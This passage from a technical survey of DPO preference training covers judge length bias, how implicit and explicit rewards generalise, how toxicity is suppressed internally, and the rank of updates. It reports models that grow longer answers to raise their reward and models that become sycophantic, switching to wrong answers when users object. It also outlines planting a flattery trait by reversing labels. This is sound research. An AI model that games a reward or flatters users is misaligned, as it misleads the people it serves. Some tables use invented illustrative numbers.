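Here $q$ combines the quality of the model with the difficulty of the prompt, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\phi$ is how strongly the judge favours longer responses. The tanh function levels off, so a response that is already much longer gains little from extra length. The corrected figure is the average of the probabilities that the fitted regression gives when the length term is set to zero. If two responses are equally good ($q = 0$), $\phi$ is 0.8 and the model's response is longer by one standard deviation, the judge prefers the model's response 65% of the time, and the corrected figure is 50%.

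With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranges only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the three instructions. The correlation with model rankings on Chatbot Arena rises from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The correction works less well for some other models. An earlier version of GPT-4 had a raw win rate of 9.4% with concise answers and 23.2% with detailed ones, and its corrected win rate still rose from 21.6% to 33.8%. The detailed answers may have been better, or the judge may also reward something that comes with detail. Dubois and colleagues mention that automatic judges reward lists, and a regression on length alone won't remove that effect. It therefore helps to report the raw win rate, the corrected win rate and the average length together.

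The choice of reward model can also affect response length. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), reinforcement learning with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise reward by making responses longer, while length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. The larger reward model also gave the best results on Arena-Hard after a correction for style.

The judge and the training labels may share biases besides the preference being measured. For example, GPT-4 both scored Zephyr's training data and judged the trained model. Using a judge from another model family reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because many models have been trained on GPT-4's output. Having two people judge 100 of the comparisons, without knowing which model wrote each response, would be a useful check on the judge.

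### The smallest convincing report

A small experiment doesn't need many benchmarks to be believable. It does need the following:

- Two baselines: the SFT checkpoint, and the same checkpoint after more SFT on the chosen responses.
- At least three seeds for every method, with the result of each.
- The average length of the responses, and the accuracy of a rule that always picks the longer response in a pair.
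- Ranking accuracy by implicit reward and by plain probability on the same unseen pairs, with the number of pairs. An estimate of label noise helps too, since noisy labels cap the accuracy.
- Win rates over the SFT checkpoint, raw and corrected for length, from a judge that had no part in labelling the data.

The table below brings these measurements together, using invented numbers for a model of 1 billion parameters tested on 2,000 unseen pairs. The numbers are means over three seeds, with the range in brackets. Always picking the longer response agrees with 64% of the labels.

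| | SFT checkpoint | More SFT on chosen responses | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy by implicit reward, % | undefined, as all rewards are zero | 57 (56–58) | 67 (66–69) |
| Accuracy by plain probability, % | 44 | 44 (44–45) | 46 (45–46) |
| Raw win rate, % | 50 | 54 (52–56) | 62 (58–65) |
| Length-corrected win rate, % | 50 | 53 (51–55) | 53 (49–55) |
| Average length, tokens | 210 | 225 (220–230) | 320 (300–340) |

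The model in this run most likely learned to write longer responses. Its accuracy by implicit reward is only 3 points above what length alone achieves, its responses have grown by half, and when the win rate is corrected for length, DPO does no better than imitating the chosen responses. A paper that reported only the accuracy and the raw win rate could present the same run as a clear success for DPO.

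## Testing on new wordings and new subjects

A model may rank unseen pairs accurately only because they resemble its training data, so researchers also test it on new wordings and new subjects. Suppose a training pair is about descaling a kettle, and the chosen response explains how to use citric acid. An unseen pair from the same dataset might be about cleaning an oven. To test a change of wording, researchers keep the kettle question and rewrite both responses to make the same points in other words. To test a change of subject, they use pairs about something the training data barely covered, such as Python functions. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, so a single "out-of-distribution" score can mislead.

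Most experiments of this kind compare DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained on the same pairs. Developers can use either to label new pairs, so it matters which one is more accurate on unfamiliar text.

### The gap on other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained three instruction-following models on UltraFeedback, HH-RLHF or votes from Chatbot Arena. They trained each model both with DPO and as an explicit reward model, using three seeds. They measured ranking accuracy on unseen pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over the three training datasets.

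| Model | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 73.4 | 74.5 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 78.8 | 77.8 | 66.1 | 67.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 77.8 | 77.6 | 64.1 | 67.3 |

On unseen pairs of the same kind, the explicit and implicit rewards are about equally accurate, with the explicit one ahead in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit reward is ahead in over 90% of comparisons, with an average lead of 3 points and a maximum of 7. But even the explicit reward's accuracy falls by about 10 points on other datasets, so most of the loss is not due to the type of reward.

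The lead also depends on the datasets. For Gemma-2B, the implicit reward was slightly ahead in 4 of the 15 combinations of training dataset and unfamiliar test dataset. On RewardBench, it scored 60.1% against 56.3% after training on Chatbot Arena votes, but trailed by 7 points after training on HH-RLHF and by 6 after training on UltraFeedback.

These comparisons change prompts, responses and labellers at once. One of the test datasets, Nectar, also takes some of its prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. Lin and colleagues therefore ran two narrower tests with Gemma-2B. In one, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with labels from the same people. In the other, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models write new responses, which GPT-4 labelled. The explicit reward was more accurate in both tests. Neither test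 isolates wording, though, because a different model's responses also differ in content.

The gap also affected later training. Lin and colleagues ran DPO on Gemma-2B, sampled eight new responses per prompt from the trained model, and used either the explicit or the implicit reward to pick the best and worst for another round. After two rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one. This single comparison on one small model suggests that a developer who wants to label new pairs should train a separate reward model.

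### Why wording affects the two rewards differently

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trace the gap to what a training step changes. (Razin also led the work on likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and Lin led the comparison above.)

An explicit reward model processes the whole response, takes the hidden embedding after the last token, and computes the score from that vector. Write $h_c$ and $h_r$ for the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in a training pair, and $h_{\text{new}}$ for that of a response outside the training data. If training changes only the added linear layer, one step changes the new response's score in proportion to

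$$\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_c - h_r\rangle$$

The score rises if the new response's embedding is closer in direction to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. Language models tend to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings, so a paraphrase's score can rise along with the original's even if they share no words.

The implicit reward adds up changes in the log-probabilities of individual tokens. The model predicts each token from a hidden embedding that doesn't yet contain that token, so at that point "yes" and "certainly" differ only in their token vectors. Training that raises the probability of "yes" need not raise the probability of "certainly", and may even lower it, because probabilities sum to one.

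For two tokens $u$ and $v$ that could follow the same text, the effect of raising $v$ on the log-probability of $u$ is proportional to

$$\rho(u,v) = \mathbb{1}[u=v] - p(u) - p(v) + \sum_w p(w)^2$$

Here $p$ is the model's current probability for a token, the sum runs over all tokens, and the first term is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The general formula allows for different preceding texts and adds up such terms over whole responses. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match but can be negative when they differ, especially if both are probable at that point, as synonyms often are.

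In this invented example, the model trains on a pair that prefers "yes" to "no". Their embeddings differ by (2, 1) − (−1, 1) = (3, 0). For "certainly", $\rho$ is −0.44 with "yes" and −0.04 with "no", so its log-probability changes by −0.44 − (−0.04) = −0.40.

| Response | Probability before | Embedding of the response | Change in explicit reward | Change in implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
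| yes (chosen) | 50% | (2, 1) | +6.0 | +0.6 |
| no (rejected) | 10% | (−1, 1) | −3.0 | −1.4 |
| certainly | 30% | (1.5, 0.5) | +4.5 | −0.4 |
| nope | 10% | (−1.5, 0) | −4.5 | −0.4 |

The two columns of changes are on different scales, so only the order within each column matters. The explicit reward now ranks "certainly" above "nope", although neither was in the training pair. The implicit rewards of both words fall by the same amount, which leaves them tied, even though "certainly" means the same as the chosen response.

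Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that the hidden embeddings stay fixed, so training changes only the linear layer or the token vectors. They also assume that every response is one token long and that both kinds of reward can fit the training pairs perfectly. On test pairs where neither response appears in the training data, the implicit reward's accuracy is exactly 50% throughout training. The explicit reward's accuracy depends on the embeddings. One direction in embedding space separates the chosen and rejected training responses by the widest margin, and the explicit reward eventually ranks correctly every test pair that this direction ranks correctly. That could be very few pairs if the embeddings are badly organised.

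Fixing the embeddings is a strong assumption, because real training changes both the hidden embeddings and the token vectors. In the earlier example of likelihood displacement, the DPO step changed only the hidden embedding, and the probability of a token outside the pair ("Yes") rose sharply. Tokens outside the training data can therefore gain different rewards in practice, but the mechanism does not guarantee that the right tokens gain.

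### New prompts with familiar answers

The theorem concerns new responses. *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* (Im and Li, 2024) reports that DPO can generalise to new prompts if the possible answers stay the same. It uses Anthropic's persona dataset, which has 500 statements that fit each trait and 500 that don't. Each prompt asks the model whether it would say one of these statements. For the trait "risk-averse", the model should answer "Yes" to a statement about playing it safe and "No" to one about enjoying large risks.

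Im and Li's main analysis also fixes the hidden embeddings and uses one-token answers. The effect of a training pair on the margin of a new pair is then proportional to a product of two factors:

$$\langle y_c - y_r,\; y'_c - y'_r\rangle \times \langle g(x),\, g(x')\rangle$$

The left-hand factor compares the answers, with each token written as a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. It is 2 if both pairs prefer the same token to the same other token, −2 if they rank the same two tokens in opposite orders, and 0 if they have no token in common. The right-hand factor compares the hidden embeddings of the two prompts. Training prompts therefore help most with a new prompt when they have similar embeddings and the same preferred answer. If the answers are entirely new, the product is zero, which is why training does not change how the implicit reward compares them in the theorem of Razin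 and colleagues.

Im and Li extend this to many values by assuming that each value forms two clusters of prompts on opposite sides of a shared centre, and that different values vary along perpendicular directions. They prove that, with enough examples and little spread within each cluster, DPO soon ranks all training pairs correctly and generalises to new prompts from the same clusters. The training time needed is proportional to the number of values and inversely proportional to the square of beta.

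The bound on the error is too loose to apply to real datasets. With $K$ values and $Q$ examples in each cluster, its simplified form is

$$\text{error} \le 2KQ^2\, e^{-Q^{1/4}/6}$$

An error rate can't exceed 1, so this bound is informative only when it falls below 1. For a single value, that requires $Q$ to exceed about 5.6 billion. Im and Li also derive a tighter bound, but the theory is more useful for predicting what helps than for predicting how much it helps.

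The researchers tested the theory's predictions by training all the parameters of Llama 2 7B on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas. Before training, the embeddings of different personas were nearly at right angles once the component shared by all statements was removed, as the theory assumes. As predicted, margins grew more slowly with more personas, on both training and test statements. However, slower growth over the same number of steps doesn't show that a longer run would generalise worse. The experiment also used "Yes" and "No" for every persona, whereas the theorem requires different values to have different pairs of answers. The theory doesn't cover the harder case of values that conflict, because it assumes values at right angles, which neither help nor hinder each other.

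### Agreement in other words

Razin and colleagues used statements from the same persona dataset to test the effect of wording. The chosen response always agreed with the statement, and the rejected one always disagreed. They wrote four responses of each kind for training and two paraphrases of each kind for testing.

| | Agreeing (chosen) | Disagreeing (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Training | "A truthful reply is" or "In my view, the answer is", followed by "yes" or "sure" | "Considering the statement, I say" or "My judgement:", followed by "no" or "never" |
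| Paraphrase | "My response would be", followed by "certainly" or "absolutely" | "I lean toward", followed by "not really" or "nope" |

The experiment used four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. All their parameters were trained on 80 prompts for 50 epochs, with three seeds per model, and another 40 prompts were held back for testing. With the original responses, both kinds of reward ranked every pair correctly, including those with new prompts. With the paraphrases, the explicit reward still ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit reward ranked about 2% correctly. Changing the learning rate or beta made no real difference.

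Chance is about 50%, so a score of 2% means that the implicit reward almost always ranked the disagreeing paraphrase higher. The paraphrases' opening words may explain this. Half of the rejected training responses open with "My", and DPO makes that opening less probable. Both agreeing paraphrases also open with "My", whereas the disagreeing ones open with "I", which no training response does. The shared opening could therefore push the ranking the wrong way. If the paraphrases had swapped openings, the score might have been far above 50%.

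This would still support the claim that the implicit reward depends on tokens, since the opening word has nothing to do with agreement. But it limits what we can conclude from the 2% figure. Adding more prompts, models and seeds only repeats the test with the same four paraphrases. The experiment shows that rewording can completely reverse an implicit reward that ranks all the original responses correctly, but not how often this happens with ordinary paraphrases.

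Explicit rewards also got their perfect score on an easy case. Agreement was always the right answer, so a reward model could ignore the prompt and just tell agreeing phrases from disagreeing ones. The models' embeddings separated these phrases before any reward training. The widest-margin direction ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly for the instruction-tuned models and about 97% of them for the base models.

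### UltraFeedback in other words and on other subjects

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. GPT-4.1 then paraphrased the responses in 200 test pairs and translated them into French and Spanish. In a manual check of 40 paraphrases, one had changed the meaning. To test a change of subject, the researchers used mathematics and code pairs from RewardBench and mathematics pairs from RewardMATH. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the six models and three seeds.

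| Test pairs | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, unseen pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| **Average of the three rewordings** | **66.5** | **60.2** |
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| **Average of mathematics and code** | **62.1** | **72.0** |

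The explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit reward in all 18 comparisons on the unseen pairs and in all 18 on their paraphrases. Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards are less robust to new wording, but the size of the drops in accuracy gives this conclusion less support. Paraphrasing lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 6.5 points and the implicit reward's by 6.7. Translation into French lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 10.7 points and the implicit reward's by 3.0. The explicit reward does better on reworded text mainly because it was already 10.6 points ahead on the original text.

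Razin and colleagues explain that lead in the same way. Unseen responses from the same dataset also make familiar kinds of points in new words, so even an ordinary test involves some new wording. This is plausible, but Lin and colleagues found a gap of only 0 to 3 points on unseen UltraFeedback pairs. Lin and colleagues trained on far more data for one or two epochs, whereas Razin and colleagues repeated 2,000 pairs for five epochs, until both rewards ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly. A larger dataset covers more ways of saying the same thing, which could help the implicit reward more than the explicit one. Training on 2,000, 20,000 and 60,000 pairs with the same settings would show whether the gap closes.

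The results for new subjects are less clear than the average of 72.0% against 62.1% suggests. The implicit reward scores 22 points higher on RewardBench's mathematics pairs but only ties on RewardMATH, so its advantage may come from how RewardBench's pairs were put together rather than from being better at judging mathematics. Lin and colleagues tested Gemma-2B on RewardBench's reasoning section, which covers mathematics and code. The explicit reward did better after training on UltraFeedback (83.0% against 71.7%), but the implicit reward did better after training on Chatbot Arena votes (73.6% against 62.0%). Both papers include cases where the implicit reward does better on a new subject, but neither shows how to predict when it will.

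Razin and colleagues also trained the six models on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH. On unseen pairs from that set, both rewards scored about 97%. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the explicit reward scored 98.8% and the implicit one 51.5%. They treat this as another change of wording, since the subject stays the same. The gap is the largest in their more realistic tests, but the explicit reward's score is suspiciously high. Models with as few as 1 billion parameters are unlikely to have learned to check solutions almost perfectly from 1,000 pairs. They more probably learned some feature of style or layout that separates right from wrong solutions in both sets. An explicit reward can also rely on a shortcut, and testing it on a second dataset doesn't reveal this if the same shortcut works there.

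Two further experiments with Llama-3.1-8B narrow down the cause of the gap. An explicit reward computed from the average embedding of all tokens, instead of the last token's embedding, did about as well as the standard version. An implicit reward without the reference model did about as badly as the standard implicit reward. Another kind of reward comes from a language model that answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether a response is correct. Across all six models, these rewards behaved much like explicit rewards. Their accuracy was 71.4% on unseen UltraFeedback pairs and 66.6% on reworded ones.

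### Recognising answers that the model can't write

An older explanation for the gap is that recognising a correct answer is often easier than producing one. DPO trains the language model itself, so the model might need to learn to write good answers before its implicit reward could recognise them. An explicit reward model only has to learn to recognise them.

Razin and colleagues tested this with the problem of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. It is easy to check a proposed route by confirming that each step follows an existing link, but finding one is believed to become extremely hard as networks grow. The researchers trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points each, with a valid route as the chosen response and an invalid one as the rejected response.

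On 200 new networks, the DPO-trained model's implicit reward picked the valid route 99.3% of the time, and the explicit reward picked it 98.0% of the time. But when the model had to write a route itself, with one attempt per network, it produced no valid routes for either the training or the test networks.

The mathematics explains how this is possible. Suppose the reward has to place every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can achieve this without increasing its total probability of answering correctly by more than a factor of

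$$e^{\delta/\beta}$$

With a margin of 1 and a beta of 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model answers correctly once in a trillion attempts, the trained model may still do so only about once in 45 million. The implicit reward depends on the relative change in probability, which can be large while the probability remains tiny.

The puzzle is artificial, and the explicit reward had no advantage on it that needed explaining. But the result shows that an implicit reward can work even when generating an answer is harder than checking one. It doesn't show whether that difficulty makes DPO-trained models write worse responses than models trained with reinforcement learning, which Razin and colleagues treat as a separate question.

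### Traits that spread beyond the pairs

Preference training can also change behaviour that none of the pairs is about. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found an example in the published training of OLMo-3-7B. They asked models 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answers correctly, then objected to the answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

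In nearly half of OLMo-3-7B's preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, following the size rule of Geng and colleagues. For most of the rest, the responses came from a pool of 23 models, and GPT-4.1 judged them. Blank and colleagues trained the model's SFT checkpoint on different parts of this data.

| Training after SFT | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
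| DPO on all the pairs | 32% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs only | 35% |
| DPO on the Qwen pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |

Reversing the labels leaves the texts unchanged, so the effect on sycophancy comes from the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses. SFT on the chosen responses raised sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did, while six other methods that learn from a contrast raised it at least as much as DPO.

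The pairs contain almost nothing that resembles this behaviour. Only 4% have more than one turn, and a text search found just 11 pairs in which the user corrects a fact, none of them sycophantic. A judge model labelled about 6% of the chosen responses, and about 6% of the rejected ones, as agreeing with the user's stance. When only one response in a pair accepts a false premise, it is the chosen one just 10.6% of the time, so the labels discourage this form of sycophancy.

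Blank and colleagues attribute the effect to a difference between the two Qwen models, the larger of which is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller. When they repeated the training with 15 pairs of models from three families, the log of the ratio between the paired models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Pan and colleagues' formula for the best possible DPO model also suggests a log ratio. That model's implicit reward is, up to a constant, the log of the ratio between the two sources' probabilities for a response. The reward therefore includes every difference between the two models, even those the developer didn't want.

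The correlation doesn't prove that sycophancy itself spreads. Larger models in these families are often more sycophantic and more capable, so a wide gap in sycophancy usually comes with a wide gap in quality. Several of the objections are also phrased as orders, so a model that has become better at following instructions might obey them more often. Pairs in which the more capable model is less sycophantic would help to separate these explanations.

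One method of finding suspicious pairs uses the model's internal activations to identify those that most resemble the unwanted change. In earlier work by others, removing 30,000 pairs found this way eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behaviour, but here removing 60,000 had no clear effect. Blank and colleagues also tried logit-linear selection, which looks for pairs whose chosen response gains most in probability, relative to the rejected one, when a system prompt asks for the trait. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring Qwen pairs raised sycophancy less than 3 points more than training on 25,000 random pairs did, although the method did work on an older dataset, Tulu 2.5. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to reproduce the full effect, which suggests that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset.

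Changing the source of the responses is more promising. The pairs from the pool of 23 models increased sycophancy less than half as much as the full dataset did. In the official training of Tulu 3 8B, which also drew on many models, sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues kept the Tulu prompts but generated the responses with the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled.

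These results qualify the earlier case for building pairs from two models of the same family. The developer should first test both models for traits that would be unwelcome in the student, and avoid pairs in which the model that writes the chosen responses has much more of one. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) raises a related concern about efficiency by comparing data from a single pair of models with the OLMo 2 1B preference mix, which draws on many models and a judge. With the same prompts and the same difference in quality, the single-pair data produced larger margins without a matching improvement in the trained model's abilities. The paper attributes this to features that identify the generating model and make the two responses in each pair easy to tell apart.

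Blank and colleagues only trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the evidence on smaller models is weak. In a Stanford student project, *Stylized user preference alignment with Direct Preference Optimization*, Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira (2025) used a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model to write new chosen responses for UltraFeedback in a sycophantic, authoritative or persuasive tone. They then trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on each version of the dataset. All three models did worse than the SFT checkpoint on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, and the sycophantic one tended to praise the user instead of answering.

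The comparison with ordinary UltraFeedback is unreliable because that run lasted two epochs with beta at 0.1, while the others lasted 100 steps with beta at 0.0075. The benchmark figures are also relative, since each is the share of the other five models that a model beat. Breuch and Cardoso Ferreira had no version in which Gemma wrote the chosen responses in a neutral tone, so the effect of the tone can't be separated from the effect of learning from Gemma.

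A better small-scale test would plant a trait in some of the pairs and leave the rest of the dataset unchanged. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which studies models deliberately trained to have a known quirk, lists four ways to do this: reversing labels, rewriting responses in place, adding pairs from another dataset, and generating new ones. Reversing labels is the cleanest for studying spread, because it leaves every text as it was. An experimenter could reverse labels to favour flattering answers to cooking questions, then measure flattery on new cooking questions, on the same questions reworded, and on questions about tax. A control run should reverse the same number of cooking labels at random. If flattery on the tax questions rises in the first run but not in the control, the trait has spread.

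## What DPO changes inside a small model

When DPO stops a model from writing toxic text, the model may have lost the ability to do so or may use it less often. Researchers can't easily distinguish these cases by testing outputs, because the model gives the same harmless answers in both. With open weights, they can also compare the model's parameters and internal activity before and after training.

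A language model of the usual kind processes each token through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running sum, a vector to which every layer adds something. The running sum after the last layer is the hidden embedding. Part of what a layer adds comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens. The rest comes from several thousand neurons. Each neuron has two vectors of parameters, $k_i$ and $v_i$, and changes the running sum $x$ as follows:

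$$x \;\to\; x + \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(k_i \cdot x)$$

The function $f$ leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into values near zero. The activation $m_i$ depends on the text, but the neuron always adds the same direction $v_i$. Adding $v_i$ makes tokens whose vectors point in that direction more probable.

### Steering around toxicity in GPT-2 medium

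Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, looked for such directions in GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million parameters and 24 layers of 4,096 neurons. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to recognise toxic online comments from the running sum in the last layer. It was 94% accurate, and its parameters give a direction for toxicity. They then picked the 128 neurons whose $v_i$ came closest to this direction. These neurons mostly promote swear words, insults and sexual terms.

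To test whether the directions affect toxicity, the researchers subtracted each one from the model's running sum as it wrote. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, subtracting the probe's direction lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245, and subtracting a single neuron's direction lowered it to 0.305.

The DPO dataset had 24,576 pairs built from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the chosen response was GPT-2's own continuation of the sentence, and the rejected response was one GPT-2 generated with its activations pushed towards what the probe classed as toxic. The validation loss stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs, when the toxicity score had fallen to 0.208.

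DPO hardly changed the toxic neurons' vectors or any other parameters, but the neurons' activations on the test prompts dropped. Lee and colleagues traced this to many tiny changes in earlier layers, which together shift the residual stream to a region where the toxic neurons activate less.

As an invented example, suppose the running sum is (2, 1) and its second coordinate represents toxicity. A toxic neuron with $k = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0, 3)$ has an activation of 2 and adds (0, 6), so toxicity rises from 1 to 7. After DPO, the neuron's $k$ and $v$ are the same, but a thousand neurons in earlier layers each add an extra (−0.002, 0). The running sum is now (0, 1), so the toxic neuron's activation is zero and toxicity stays at 1.

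Lee and colleagues confirmed that the toxic behaviour can return, so the training had not removed it. The model's predictions also suggest this. Lee and colleagues list three prompts for which the original model's most probable next token was a swear word, and after DPO that word was still among the five most probable tokens each time. If a model always picks its most probable token, moving a swear word from first place to third is enough to keep it out of the text.

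### The same pairs in four models

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the training with the same pairs on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. They then measured how much of the reduction in toxicity comes from weaker activation of toxic neurons. Using a technique called activation patching, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons in the original model to their average values after DPO, and left everything else unchanged. If weaker activation of these neurons were the main cause, patching them should lower toxicity nearly as much as DPO does. They used a different toxicity classifier, so their scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

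| Model | Before | After DPO | Toxic neurons patched | Share of DPO's effect | All toxicity-reducing neurons patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 24% | 0.139 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 2.5% | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 16.5% | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 3.1% | 0.278 |

These results confirm part of the earlier account. In all four models, the neurons' $v_i$ vectors kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with their old values, and small changes across the network added up to a large change in output. But weaker activation of toxic neurons explains at most a quarter of the drop in toxicity, even in GPT-2 medium, so the many small changes must lower toxicity mainly in other ways. In the invented example, the thousand neurons could each add (0, −0.006) instead. The toxic neuron would then activate as strongly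 as before, but toxicity would still end at 1.

Yang and colleagues measured how each neuron's contribution to the toxicity direction changed. Between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less after DPO, and the rest contributed more. These changes partly cancel, and the drop in toxicity is their net effect. The researchers divided the neurons that contributed less into four groups, based on whether $v_i$ points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before training. Patching all four groups (last column of the table) matched or beat DPO in two models and came close in the others.

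That result is less informative than it looks, because the four groups together contain every neuron whose change lowered toxicity by this measure and none whose change raised it. Patching only the toxicity-lowering changes should lower toxicity even if the changes were largely random. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how a neuron's activation shifted and how closely the neuron aligned with the toxicity direction. Training the same models on the same pairs with random labels would show which shifts come from learning to avoid toxicity and which would occur in any training run.

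The division of neurons into groups also depends on using a single toxicity direction. When Yang and colleagues used three directions for GPT-2 medium, roughly for swearing, milder insults and sexual terms, about 75% of neurons pointed towards toxicity on at least one direction and away from it on another, so they no longer fit into a single group.

Both papers suggest that the changes are small because DPO penalises departures from the reference model. Neither tests this explanation, and Yang and colleagues added another penalty, tuned to preserve the model's general language quality. A low learning rate and a short run would also keep the changes small.

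DPO on one set of artificial pairs made four models much less likely to write toxic text, but left the neurons that promote it in place. Toxicity is an unusual case, because a single word can make a sentence toxic and the models had seen a lot of toxic language in pretraining. An ability that needs many steps, such as writing a working program, might be easier to damage. Even if the parameters barely changed, that ability might not survive, because small changes at each step could add up. The studies therefore don't show that all preference training only suppresses behaviour.

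### Is the change low-rank?

Another way to describe the effect of DPO is to ask how many independent directions its parameter changes use. If there are only a few, the change is low-rank. The answer depends heavily on how one counts. Any matrix of changes splits into separate directions, each with a strength $s_i$. One can count every direction with at least 1% of the largest strength, $s_1$, or use the stable rank:

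$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i s_i^2}{s_1^2}$$

A matrix with one direction of strength 10 and a hundred of strength 1 has a rank of 101 but a stable rank of 2.

In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) tested whether a concentrated change is related to the preferences. He first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with SFT, then ran DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs. A control run used the same pairs with the labels swapped in a random half, so there was no overall preference to learn. The two rank measures are given as percentages of their highest possible values.

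| | DPO, original labels | DPO, half the labels swapped | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions above 1% of the strongest | 96.6 | 96.7 | 99.6 |
| Stable rank | 5.3 | 5.5 | 43.6 |
| Ranking accuracy on unseen pairs | 65 | 51 | – |

The change from DPO has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones. As a result, it looks almost as diffuse as noise by the simple count, but eight times as concentrated by stable rank. The control's change has the same shape, although the control learned nothing about which responses are better. The strongest directions of the two changes overlap by 0.27, on a scale where identical sets of directions score 1 and random ones at most 0.04. This is close to the 0.28 overlap between the first DPO run and a second one with the original labels, a new seed and a new sample of data.

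So a low stable rank isn't evidence that preferences are simple or superficial, because training on Wikipedia text with the words in random order produced an even more concentrated change. The test covers only DPO on one small model, and with about 190 unseen pairs, the 65% is uncertain by 7 points either way. The preference could also lie in the weaker directions, which the overlap measure ignores. A more direct test would subtract the control's changes from the real run's and check whether the remainder is larger or more consistent than the difference between two seeds.

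A stronger form of the low-rank account, which *MetaSteer* (2026) starts from, treats DPO as adding one fixed direction to the running sum. The difference in log-probability between two single tokens does depend on one direction, as in the earlier example of "No" and "Never". Extending this to whole responses requires an approximation that holds only for small changes. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) tested a single direction on Gemma-2-2B-it, the average difference between the model's activations for chosen and rejected UltraFeedback responses. Adding this direction lowered a preference loss on unseen pairs from 6.99 to 5.39. The paper concludes that a fixed direction captures some of the preference but can't represent the parts that depend on the prompt.

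Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, attributes most of the effect of alignment in Llama-3.2-1B to one middle layer and a few directions. But he compared Meta's base model with its released Instruct version on only 80 pairs from HH-RLHF. The two models differ by all of the Instruct version's post-training, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of DPO.

### Can preferences be kept apart by topic?

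If DPO changed different parameters for different topics, a developer could add or remove one preference without disturbing the others. The closest evidence comes from *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki, 2026), which argues that DPO's changes are sparse, meaning that most parameters barely move. Chosen and rejected responses have a lot in common, so much of their effect on the parameters cancels. In experiments on GPT-2, DPO training on one task interfered with another up to 35 times less than SFT did.

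However, one would expect any smaller change to cause less interference between tasks, and DPO often changes a model far less than SFT does. Altaf measured the released checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B and found that SFT had changed the parameters by 9.8% of their size and DPO by less than 0.5%. Comparing DPO and SFT runs that change the model by the same amount would show whether DPO still causes less interference.

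Apparent sparsity can also come from rounding. Many models store their parameters in a 16-bit format that discards very small changes. In Altaf's early runs, which trained in this format, 77 to 98% of the parameters never changed. When he kept them at higher precision, nearly all of them changed. Interference between tasks is also only one way training can spill over. OLMo-3-7B picked up sycophancy from preference pairs about other things, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that preferences stay within their topic.

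### Do the first tokens carry the change?

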